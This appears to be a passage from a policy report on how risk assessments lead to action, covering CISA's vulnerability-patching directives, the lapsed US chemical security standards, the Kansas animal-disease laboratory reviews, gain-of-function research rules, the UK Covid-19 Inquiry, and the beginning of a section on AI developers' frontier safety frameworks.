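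The health department may already have some of the missing information, because grant recipients must submit a report after each required exercise and after responding to a real emergency. GAO suggested using these reports to identify gaps. It also cited the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, which requires its grant recipients to report every year on how well they can meet each capability and uses the answers in a national preparedness report. The health department accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, including one to each of its two agencies to start collecting this information.

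## What happened when rules on patching and chemical security began or ended

Since late 2021, US civilian agencies have had to fix certain software flaws by a set date. In July 2023, about 3,200 US chemical facilities stopped having to meet federal anti-terrorism standards. Both sets of rules required action once a risk had been identified. Each covered only some organisations, so researchers can compare those it covered with those it did not.

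### A list of flaws with deadlines

The patching rule, CISA's *BOD 22-01*, is a binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies must follow. It was issued in November 2021 and created the list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). CISA adds a flaw to the list if the flaw is in the public register of software flaws, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update.

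Agencies had to repair each listed flaw by a deadline, which by default was two weeks for flaws registered in 2021 or later and six months for older ones. CISA could change the deadline but gave no waivers, and an agency that could not repair a machine in time had to take it off the network. Agencies reported their progress through a shared federal dashboard. From October 2022, any agency not yet connected to it had to file an update every two weeks.

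CISA's list is a very simple threat assessment based only on whether attackers have used a flaw. CISA chose that criterion because attackers had used less than 4% of registered flaws, and because the usual severity scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The list relies on observed attacks, so it avoids the expert guesswork that weakened the DHS bioterrorism assessment. But CISA can't add a flaw until attackers have used it against somebody. Attackers used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

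According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the order also did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline. The pressure to comply came from a yearly report on their progress, which CISA had to send to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director.

### Why listed flaws get repaired sooner

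Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, measured how quickly organisations repaired flaws on CISA's list. He works for Bitsight, which sells security ratings and so has a commercial interest in showing that many organisations are slow to patch. Bitsight's 2023 scans covered the internet-facing machines of 1.4 million organisations and could detect 7,772 flaws, 195 of them on the list. The median repair time was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for the others.

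Part of the 447-day difference in repair time arises because CISA lists the kind of flaw that people would hurry to repair anyway. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were rated critical, the highest severity, compared with 30% of the rest. Organisations repaired listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast as other high-severity flaws. For medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. CISA also lists a flaw only once a remedy exists, and some of the other flaws may not have had one.

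News that attackers are using a flaw also alarms people, whether or not CISA lists it. Edwards found that organisations repaired the listed flaws used by ransomware gangs about 2.5 times as fast, on average, as other listed flaws with similar deadlines. CISA did not publicly label flaws as used in ransomware attacks until October 2023, so the label can explain little of the difference in 2023. Most organisations must have learned about the ransomware elsewhere or had another reason to hurry.

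CISA's own estimate of the gap is much smaller. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative* reports that federal agencies and other organisations enrolled with CISA repaired listed flaws an average of nine days sooner than others, or 36 days sooner on internet-facing machines. These figures are means for a different group of organisations, so they don't contradict Bitsight's medians. But the gap can be nine days or 447 depending on who measures it and how, so it is a poor guide to the effect of listing.

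### Agencies under the order and everyone else

Every organisation can read the list, but only federal agencies have to meet its deadlines, so comparing the two groups on the same listed flaws is a better test of the order. Edwards found that the share of flaws fixed on time was 63% higher at agencies than at other organisations. Bitsight's announcement of the findings gives 56%. Both percentages are relative, and the absolute gap averaged about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, for example, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

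The two groups faced the same flaws, attackers and news coverage, so this comparison removes most of the bias in the raw gap. Agencies still differ from other organisations in ways that could affect how fast they patch. Many are large, and Edwards found that organisations with more employees repaired flaws faster. An older directive already required agencies to repair serious flaws on internet-facing systems, and CISA scans their networks and sends them weekly reports. But agencies were probably not just better at patching to begin with, because the government sector, which includes state and local bodies, was among the slowest that Edwards measured.

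CISA's before-and-after figures are consistent with this. After the list began, the number of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. If federal agencies would have improved by only 31% without the order, they would have had 69 of these long exposures left for every 100 at the start. They actually had 28, so on that assumption the order removed nearly 60% of the long exposures that would otherwise have remained.

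That estimate is rough because CISA was assessing its own policy and the two groups may have started from very different levels. But CISA and Bitsight have different interests and used different methods, and both found agencies ahead, so the order very probably sped up repairs. The 15-point gain is similar to what the best voluntary warnings achieved in randomised trials, though the trials included any repair and Bitsight counted only those made by the deadline.

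Agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of the critical flaws that CISA wanted fixed within a week. They may also have met some deadlines by leaving unlisted flaws open for longer, and neither comparison measures that delay. Security teams can have little capacity for repairs. Research by the security firms Kenna Security and Cyentia, cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), found that companies fix only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month.

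These figures also do not measure how many break-ins the order prevented. An attacker who finds one flaw repaired may use another, or may have broken in before the repair. To estimate prevented break-ins, researchers would have to compare intrusions at agencies and at other organisations before and after 2021. The order could distort that comparison, because agencies that check their systems more closely will discover more intrusions.

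### Directive 26-04: four questions and a shorter deadline

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced both BOD 22-01 and the older directive on internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Agencies now answer four questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine from a public network?
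- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploiting it give the attacker total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The answers determine the deadline. The table below rearranges the results that CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives for all 16 combinations of answers. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether somebody has already broken into the machine.

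| On the KEV list? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if not publicly exposed | Deadline if publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
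| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |

Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* includes a sample record for a flaw that attackers are using, which gives them total control but which they can't exploit automatically. Suppose CISA has listed this flaw, and an agency finds it on a public web server and on a database server that outsiders can't reach. The agency has three days to fix the web server and must also check it for intruders, because a patch doesn't usually remove someone who is already inside. It has 14 days to fix the database server. If it disconnected the web server from the internet, it would have 14 days to fix that server too.

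If CISA had not listed the flaw, the web server's deadline would have been 14 days, and the database server could have waited until its next major upgrade. The longest deadline for a listed flaw is now 14 days, whereas CISA had mostly allowed three weeks since early 2022. ComplianceHub (2026) reports that in August an old flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server that lets attackers run code remotely got a three-day deadline. Another old flaw, in a component called libuser, got two weeks; attackers can use it only if they are already inside the machine.

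The four questions cover more of a risk assessment than the list did alone. KEV status and automation relate to the threat, public exposure to vulnerability, and the attacker's degree of control to consequences. But none of them covers what the machine is used for. CISA once explained that a listed flaw matters more in a web server with access to customer accounts than in an internal system that holds the cafeteria menu. The table often gives the internal system more time, but a public server with the cafeteria menu would have the same deadline as a public server with tax records.

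The new directive also lets agencies postpone many repairs. When CISA applied the criteria at one agency, only 1% of flaws needed repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, thinks CISA was right to allow this, because agencies would ignore an order to patch everything promptly. But Sistany worries that three of the four questions are really about how likely an outsider is to find the flaw. A deep design fault in an internal system may therefore be among the last repaired, and attackers can also read the criteria.

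According to Sistany, CISA also changed the deadline so that it now runs from the day CISA lists the flaw or the day the agency records it on the federal dashboard, whichever comes first. If the deadline runs from when an agency finds a flaw, the agency could be encouraged to search less. Sistany argues that the dashboard prevents this, because it receives scan data automatically and CISA would notice if an agency stopped looking. Without such a record, a regulator could not easily tell an organisation with few flaws from one that had stopped looking for them.

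### Doubts about the three-day deadline

The directive gives agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new deadlines. The Record questioned whether agencies short of money and security expertise could sort their flaws correctly and finish the urgent repairs in three days. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, replied that three days should be enough and that CISA would help agencies that struggled, including with the checks for intruders.

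Agencies missed many one-week deadlines under the old directive, which is a reason to doubt that they will meet three-day ones. The three-day group may be small, but the 1% figure comes from a single agency. Even at 1%, an agency with 200,000 open flaws across its machines would have to repair 2,000 in three days.

Agencies may also have to answer some of the questions themselves. CISA says it publishes the answers on listing, automation and control for every registered flaw. Garrity puts the coverage of CISA's ratings at only 45.8%, though he works for VulnCheck, which sells competing ratings. For an unlisted flaw on a public server, the deadline is three days if attackers can automate the attack and gain total control, and 60 days if neither is true. An overworked team that has to judge both points itself therefore has a reason to choose the milder answers.

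Meanwhile, organisations in general are falling behind. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, quoted by CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations it covered fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. Sistany adds that the share left untouched rose from 12% to 16%. The remaining 58% must have been only partly repaired, leaving some affected machines open to attack.

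Security teams do not seem to have slowed down, but they fixed a smaller share of the flaws they faced. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied more than a billion repair records for Verizon's report. According to Sistany, those records show that the median completed repair still took nine days, while the number of listed flaws found on machines grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million.

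Most of these organisations are presumably not federal agencies, so the decline is not evidence that the order failed. It does support CISA's decision to let agencies postpone repairing less dangerous flaws. A fair test of the new directive would compare how many of the same flaws agencies and other organisations repair within three days, starting in December 2026. It should also count the flaws that agencies leave until the next upgrade and attackers later exploit.

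### How the chemical security rules worked

In 2007, DHS introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which tied a site's legal duties to an assessment of that site. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes how they worked. DHS listed more than 300 dangerous chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. Any facility that held, or planned to hold, more than that quantity had to report it. DHS then used mainly the quantities and concentrations to decide whether the site was high-risk and which risk tier it belonged in. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities were high-risk.

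The owner of a high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including standards for fences, access control, background checks and cybersecurity. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check that the site was following its plan, and CISA could order the owner to correct any failings. Inspectors found unmonitored intrusion alarms, poor control of mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks.

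A site's designation depended much more on the harm its chemicals could do than on evidence that anyone planned to attack it. This made designations hard to dispute, because the chemicals at a site are easier to measure than a terrorist's intentions. But the law exempted some kinds of site, including public water systems, whatever they held, so it would not have covered the waterworks in the chlorine city.

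DHS said the programme had increased security measures at the facilities it covered by nearly 60%. GAO objected in 2018 that the department was recording changes in security without measuring how much less vulnerable the facilities had become. A site that builds a second fence has more security measures, for example, but it is no harder to enter if its gate stays open at night.

The programme's results are easier to count for staff vetting. Companies can't search the government's terrorist watchlist, so CISA checked names for them, starting with the riskiest sites in 2015 and extending to all covered sites in 2019. DHS told GAO that it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent submitting names. That would be cheap if even one of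 the 13 had planned an attack, but being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone had. The checks may also have deterred people from applying for jobs.

### What ended in July 2023

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky had blocked a quick vote to extend it, arguing that Congress should first find out whether the programme duplicated other federal rules. Asking for evidence was reasonable, because the programme counted security measures without showing that they reduced vulnerability. But the lapse made that evidence harder to get by ending the inspections and reports that an evaluation would need.

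The chemical security rule changed in 2023, but DHS did not lower its estimate of the danger. Owners of facilities with high-risk chemicals now decide for themselves how much security they need, and CISA can't make them report their chemicals, write a plan or correct a fault. In 2025, more than 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of such a facility. DHS estimates that an attack could cause anything from deaths within the facility to the equivalent of a nuclear explosion, though GAO repeats the upper estimate without describing the scenario behind it.

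CISA still offers voluntary help through ChemLock, a programme that began as a pilot in 2021 and expanded after the lapse. But the number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 (96% of authorised positions) in September 2024 to 52 (25%) a year later. CISA has since greatly reduced most ChemLock services, including most on-site assessments, and former inspectors no longer visit individual facilities to offer support.

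CISA still had almost all of its chemical security staff 14 months after the standards lapsed and lost most of them during government-wide staff reductions in 2025, so the lapse did not by itself cause those cuts. It may still have made the work easier to cut, because the law no longer required the inspections that many of these people had done. If plant security changed after 2025, it would be hard to separate the effect of losing the rules from that of losing the advisers.

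GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to vet staff against the watchlist voluntarily, and seek new legal authority if needed. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026, saying that collecting personal information for this would raise legal, privacy and resource problems, and that its existing support was enough. Some of these objections have merit, since CISA does not know how many of the 45,000 facilities would take part, and people listed by mistake would need a way to appeal. But CISA's own officials had told GAO that the lack of vetting left a significant risk of an insider attack, and ChemLock can't check anyone against the watchlist. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

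The companies GAO interviewed also wanted the vetting back. Representatives of six companies, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council called its loss the most significant challenge since the programme ended. They said they used to discuss weaknesses candidly with people they knew at CISA, and some no longer knew whom to call. These views may not be typical of the industry, because GAO chose companies that had been under the standards, partly on CISA's recommendation. Facilities that had already paid for fences and guards may also want competitors to bear the same expense.

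CISA's assessments of the whole chemical sector have not filled the gap. The agency last completed one in 2015. It finished drafting another in February 2025, along with a plan to reduce the risks, but both were on hold in May 2026 while the administration reviewed the policy that called for them.

### Why the lapse is hard to evaluate

By June 2026 CISA had not assessed how the lapse affected security. GAO considered using the old inspection data, but found that CISA no longer kept them in a form that auditors could rely on. The patching order is much easier to study because anyone can scan the internet for unpatched machines, whether or not a rule is in force. An internet scan can't detect an unlocked gate at a chemical plant, so the inspections were both the means of enforcement and the main source of evidence.

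Some effects would also take years to appear. Checks against the watchlist stopped when the law expired, but a fence built in 2015 is still standing. Owners who want to save money are more likely to postpone repairs or leave a guard's job unfilled than to remove a fence. Finding security today much as it was in 2023 would therefore not show that the standards had been unnecessary.

Counting attacks would not settle the question either. Suppose each of the 3,200 sites had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack each year without the standards, and half that chance with them. Over three years, the expected number of attacks would be 0.96 without the standards and 0.48 with them. If attacks occur independently, the chance of no attack in that time is about 38% without the standards and 62% with them. A lack of successful attacks since 2023 would therefore be only weak evidence that the facilities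 are as safe as before. Likewise, a lack of major attacks while the standards were in force would not prove that they worked.

Facilities regulated under the maritime security law offer a better comparison. They were exempt from the chemical standards, so the lapse did not change their obligations. Researchers could compare alarms, background checks and repairs at similar sites under the two sets of rules over several years. This would resemble Bitsight's comparison of federal agencies with other organisations, and it would measure security without waiting for an attack. Access would be difficult, because CISA can't require facilities formerly covered by the standards to let anyone in, and the owners who volunteer will probably be those with the fewest security problems.

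## Inquiries and case histories in biological safety

Legislatures and public inquiries can demand answers, whereas researchers studying a chemical plant need its owner's cooperation. The US Congress withheld construction money for an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas until scientists had reviewed its risks. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry made officials hand over their planning records and testify. There is less evidence on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, but the US government has changed its rules on this research often enough to show what prompts a change.

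### A foot-and-mouth laboratory in cattle country

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. By 2010 the United States had gone 81 years without an outbreak, and it had kept research on the virus off the mainland since 1937, according to ScienceBlog's *DHS report on risks of proposed Kansas biocontainment lab is incomplete*. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, which would replace the government's foreign animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. About 9.5% of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the Kansas site.

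DHS had modelled how far an escaped virus might travel before it chose Kansas, but GAO doubted the analysis. Congress responded in the department's fiscal year 2010 budget by barring DHS from committing construction money until it had assessed the risks of this particular site and the National Research Council had evaluated the assessment.

DHS reported in 2010 that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from somewhere else. In the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the reviewing committee pointed out that DHS had no basis for this comparison because it had never estimated the risk from elsewhere. DHS had also not calculated the cumulative risk over the laboratory's planned 50-year life. Its own figures implied a nearly 70% chance over that period that an escape would cause an infection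 outside the building, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. A constant risk of 2.4% a year is enough to produce that cumulative chance.

The committee thought the true risk could be well above 70%. DHS had not accounted for the daily washing of the large animal pens, which would probably put a lot of virus into the air, and had overlooked the university's veterinary clinics next door, where sick animals come and go. It modeled an outbreak in seven states, among cattle and pigs only, and assumed that the authorities could cull between 120 and 720 herds a day.

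Congress told DHS to correct these faults. It also froze the construction money again until a second review, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment*. DHS's new estimate in 2012 was more than 600 times lower.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | An escape that causes infection outside | An accidental escape |
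| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent yearly chance | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely causes | Contaminated objects, and workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

Some of the fall may have been real, because the architects had completed 65% of the design by 2012, whereas DHS had worked from much rougher plans in 2010. But the second committee, in the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, also blamed questionable assumptions. For at least one route of escape, DHS assumed that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. It also treated every failure as independent of the others. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will fail together one time in 10,000 only if nothing can disable both at once. A power cut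 that stops both could raise the figure to nearly one in a hundred.

Biases also multiply. If an analyst multiplies three factors that are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, which is more than the gap between the two 50-year estimates.

DHS also made errors in the other direction. It overstated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly because it ignored the building's strength. It rated natural disasters about 20 times as likely as everyday operations to cause an escape. Combined with the yearly figure of 1 in 46,000, this implies that everyday operations would release the virus about once in a million years. Two years earlier, DHS had named human error as the most likely cause of an escape. The committee said such low risks don't match experience with most complex industrial systems, and called the assessment an insufficient basis for judging the site's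 risks.

### Why DHS built it anyway

Neither committee could say whether Kansas was a suitable place, because Congress had asked them to judge the document, and the first committee was not allowed to do its own risk assessment. According to KCUR, a Kansas City radio station, Greg Baecher, who chaired the second committee, told reporters that whether to build was a political or policy decision that depended on how much risk people would accept. The same day, Kansas's two senators and its governor issued a joint statement supporting construction (Agri-Pulse, *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility*, 2012). DHS later built the laboratory for $1.25 billion and reported it finished in May 2022.

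Congress's rule allowed this outcome. DHS had to produce an assessment and wait for the review, but the review did not have to be favorable, so DHS could get the money even after a verdict of "inadequate". In the terms used for the chlorine city, Congress created a formal link but not a binding trigger.

The link still made DHS redo the analysis and helped delay construction money until June 2012, though a shortage of funds and rising costs also contributed to the delay. The case for building was strong, since both committees said that the country needed a laboratory of this kind and Plum Island was ageing.

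It is harder to say whether the assessments made the building safer. The 2012 plans strengthened it against tornadoes, and the committee thought the design sound. But DHS's analysts had not included the strengthening in their tornado estimates, which suggests that the analysts and architects were working separately. The architects were experienced in this kind of laboratory and followed international safety standards, so they might have strengthened the building in the same way without any assessment. However, the 2010 review had publicly criticised DHS's treatment of tornadoes, and someone on the design team had probably noticed.

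According to the National Research Council, DHS postponed some of its risk management work until construction began or the laboratory was close to opening. The 2012 estimates also relied on emergency services, vaccines and disease surveillance that did not yet exist but DHS expected to be ready by the opening, which was then planned for 2020.

In July 2026 the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility was still not doing the work DHS had built it for. The Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General explains why in *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026). The department took over the building in February 2024 without a complete commissioning report, the record that shows its safety systems work as intended. An outside reviewer had already found 5 failures, 117 inconclusive items and 57 missing items in the commissioning documents. By April 2026,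 fixing these problems and running laboratory space that could not be used as planned had cost at least $75.8 million.

Federal law requires a registration to handle the most dangerous pathogens, and inspectors approve one only after visiting to confirm that everything works. USDA could not meet that standard, so it has used only the two lowest of the building's four biosafety levels. It hopes to finish commissioning the third level by the end of 2026. When the inspectors reported, it had no official timeline for the fourth, which would house large animals infected with the deadliest agents. The registration rule has kept dangerous pathogens out of the building for more than four years after its completion. Two critical reviews by the country's leading scientific body had no comparable effect, because no legal requirement depended on their findings.

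### Gain-of-function research: the pause came before the study

Supporters of gain-of-function research say it can help scientists prepare for pandemics, while critics say it could start one. The argument became public in late 2011 over two laboratories' work on H5N1 bird flu. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It then commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits.

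Accidents thus caused the pause, and the assessment came later. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) complains that nobody had carried out a risk-benefit analysis before the controversy began, and that the commissioned study dealt mainly with biological risks and never weighed them against the supposed benefits. He writes for a group that campaigns against this research and calls the benefits "smoke", so he is not a neutral judge. But the missing comparison matters even to people who rate the benefits highly, because officials had to decide which experiments to fund, and separate lists of risks and benefits make that decision only slightly easier.

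The study probably influenced the content of the next rules. A federal advisory board drew on it in 2016 in advising that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review. The 2017 guidance was similarly narrow, and the government lifted the pause that December. Over the next several years, the health department's review panel considered only a handful of projects.

The panel may have reviewed so few projects because few experiments were really dangerous. But the agencies that funded the research also chose which projects to refer, so they may have failed to refer some dangerous ones, and outsiders could not easily examine the projects they kept back. The number of reviews alone doesn't show which explanation is right. An outside audit of the projects that were not referred could have helped settle the question.

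A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to start on 6 May 2025 but never took effect. Institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately.

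The office missed its deadline in September. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the new policy as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, research groups had neither the 2024 rules nor their replacement, and some had lost their funding. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics cited in the report object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic.

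### What the 2026 policy makes of an assessment

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves, or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of agents.

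If a project might produce one of these outcomes, the researchers and their institution must write a full risk-benefit assessment before the government funds it. A new independent body then has about 90 days to check that the project falls outside the ban and to advise the funding agency.

This trigger is binding, because an agency cannot fund a project that falls within the ban. But it depends on a judgement about whether a risk is "substantial" and what the research "could" cause, whereas the trigger in the rail-yard example was a number. A footnote also calls for weighing any contribution to new medical countermeasures against the possible harm, which leaves even more room for disagreement. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

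Researchers also assess their own projects first. If they report a danger, they face a long review and may lose the grant, but if they fail to recognise one, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Staying quiet is risky because the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. Many researchers may choose a safer topic instead, and the projects they never propose will not be assessed. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Supporters could reply that discouraging some experiments is the purpose.

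Events explain the timing of these changes much better than the Gryphon study does. The pause followed laboratory accidents. COVID-19 then intensified the argument, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory while others think the evidence points to animals. A new administration issued the 2025 order one day before its predecessor's policy was due to begin. The study's influence is clearest in the narrow scope of the 2017 rules, which the 2026 policy abandoned. The 2026 policy's 12 pages cite laws, an executive order and earlier policies, but no risk study. The government may have relied on classified or unpublished analysis, but outsiders cannot trace any of the seven outcomes to a finding.

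The suspensions may last into 2027. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, will keep the flagged projects on hold until the independent body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The body must be set up by 18 October. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write the guidance, until 17 November, but another allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The ban covers only federal funding, and the government says it would need a new law to stop privately funded work.

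### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency before COVID-19, although many people in Britain and abroad had thought it one of the best-prepared countries in the world. Britain's risk assessment had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest threats to the country, and the country had a national strategy for it and had tested its response in a large exercise.

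The exercise, called Cygnus, rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in 2016. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* quotes its finding that Britain's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Officials had not finished acting on its lessons when COVID-19 arrived. The newspaper says that, in the inquiry's view, no lessons were learnt. Hallett's own wording, a failure to learn "sufficiently" from exercises and earlier outbreaks, is milder and leaves open the possibility that Cygnus changed something.

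Unlike the American planners who had never heard of their department's assessments, British officials had used theirs, which ranked influenza as a high risk, and had planned for influenza. But the assessment was incomplete. Hallett found "fatal strategic flaws" in how the government assessed risks and how it planned to manage, prevent and respond to them. Planners concentrated on coping with the illness and death that a pandemic would cause, and gave too little thought to stopping its spread. They had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that they could expand quickly. They also paid too little attention to the harm that emergency measures might do, and to people who were already poor or in bad health. Officials could not tell from influenza's high ranking which of these gaps to close first.

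Hallett compares the worst-case scenarios in British risk assessments from 2014, 2016 and 2019. Throughout that period, the government's only pandemic strategy was one from 2011, which Hallett considers outdated and inflexible and which officials virtually abandoned when COVID-19 arrived. A new assessment doesn't always call for a new strategy, and each of the three may have seemed to confirm the old one, but the government had four opportunities to revise it, after the three assessments and a major exercise.

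She blames other problems as well as the assessment. The bodies responsible for emergency planning were "labyrinthine in their complexity", so it was unclear who should act on a finding. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, while advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. Health and social care were running close to capacity even in normal years, so the health service might have been unable to carry out a better strategy even if a better assessment had produced one.

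### What an inquiry can see, and what hindsight does to it

Hallett had access to far more evidence than GAO's auditors, who often had to rely on officials' statements that an assessment had been useful. Her inquiry compelled people to produce documents, gave more than 18,000 of them to participants, collected over 200 witness statements and questioned 68 witnesses in public. She notes that Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Australia chose independent expert commissions instead. These can be quicker and cheaper, but most cannot force political leaders to produce records or testify under oath.

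An inquiry with these powers can still be swayed by hindsight. The finding that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic" is the most open to this objection, because influenza was a sensible first choice and the same planners might have looked far-sighted if a new strain had arrived in 2020. The Cygnus result is much harder to dismiss. More than two years before COVID-19, officials wrote that Britain could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, even though influenza was the disease it had prepared for.

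Hindsight also distorts Hallett's argument about money. She says the enormous cost of the pandemic proves that preparedness is vital and would cost far less than going without. To judge a budget in advance, a minister needs to know the probability of a pandemic as well as its cost. Suppose a testing network costs £1 billion a year to keep ready and would save £50 billion in a pandemic. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1%, the network saves an average of £500 million a year, half of what it costs. At 3%, it saves £1.5 billion a year and is worth having. After a pandemic, the network looks like a bargain in both cases. Hallett acknowledges that politicians must choose between competing demands and may be preparing for something that never comes.

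Inquiries also follow disasters, not outbreaks that a good plan contained, so a collection of inquiry reports will make risk assessments look less useful than they are. The Kansas reviews avoided both problems because the committees wrote them before anything had gone wrong. For the same reason, nobody knows whose estimate of the risk of an escape was closer to the truth.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, much simpler planning structures and an independent statutory body for preparedness. In its response, received by January 2025, the UK government reported that it had set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, opened the national risk assessment to more outside challenge and designed a national programme of exercises. It left the inquiry's other proposals to a wider review of resilience.

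The outside challenge addresses a fault that Hallett found, and a single committee makes it clearer who should act. The government already had an accurate warning from Cygnus, so more exercises will help only if somebody follows them up. For each weakness an exercise exposes, the committee could publish who has to fix it, by when and with what money. The next inquiry would then have dated evidence of what ministers knew and did, and would have less to reconstruct after a disaster.

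## What AI developers' policies and the law require after an assessment

By November 2025, at least 12 AI developers had published frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for testing models and acting on the results. That number had more than doubled during the year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them, but laws in the European Union and California now attach legal duties to them.

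### From a test to a release

A framework usually works in five steps. Staff test a new model for a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in advance. If the model reaches it, the company applies the safeguards the framework requires, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft. Senior managers review the evidence and sign off. The company then releases the model, or holds it back if the safeguards are inadequate.

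*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal framework that pairs a measure of risk with a measure of how well safeguards work. Suppose a framework requires a model's filters to stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests once the model helps biology undergraduates complete 30% of a weapons-making test. If the students complete 35% and the filters stop only 96 requests, the company has to hold the model back. An outsider with both figures could check that it did. This would be a binding trigger, like the casualty limit in the rail-yard example.

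Real frameworks are much vaguer. All twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Some of this vagueness has a reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in 2024 that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or turn out too cautious. Its current policy instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe.

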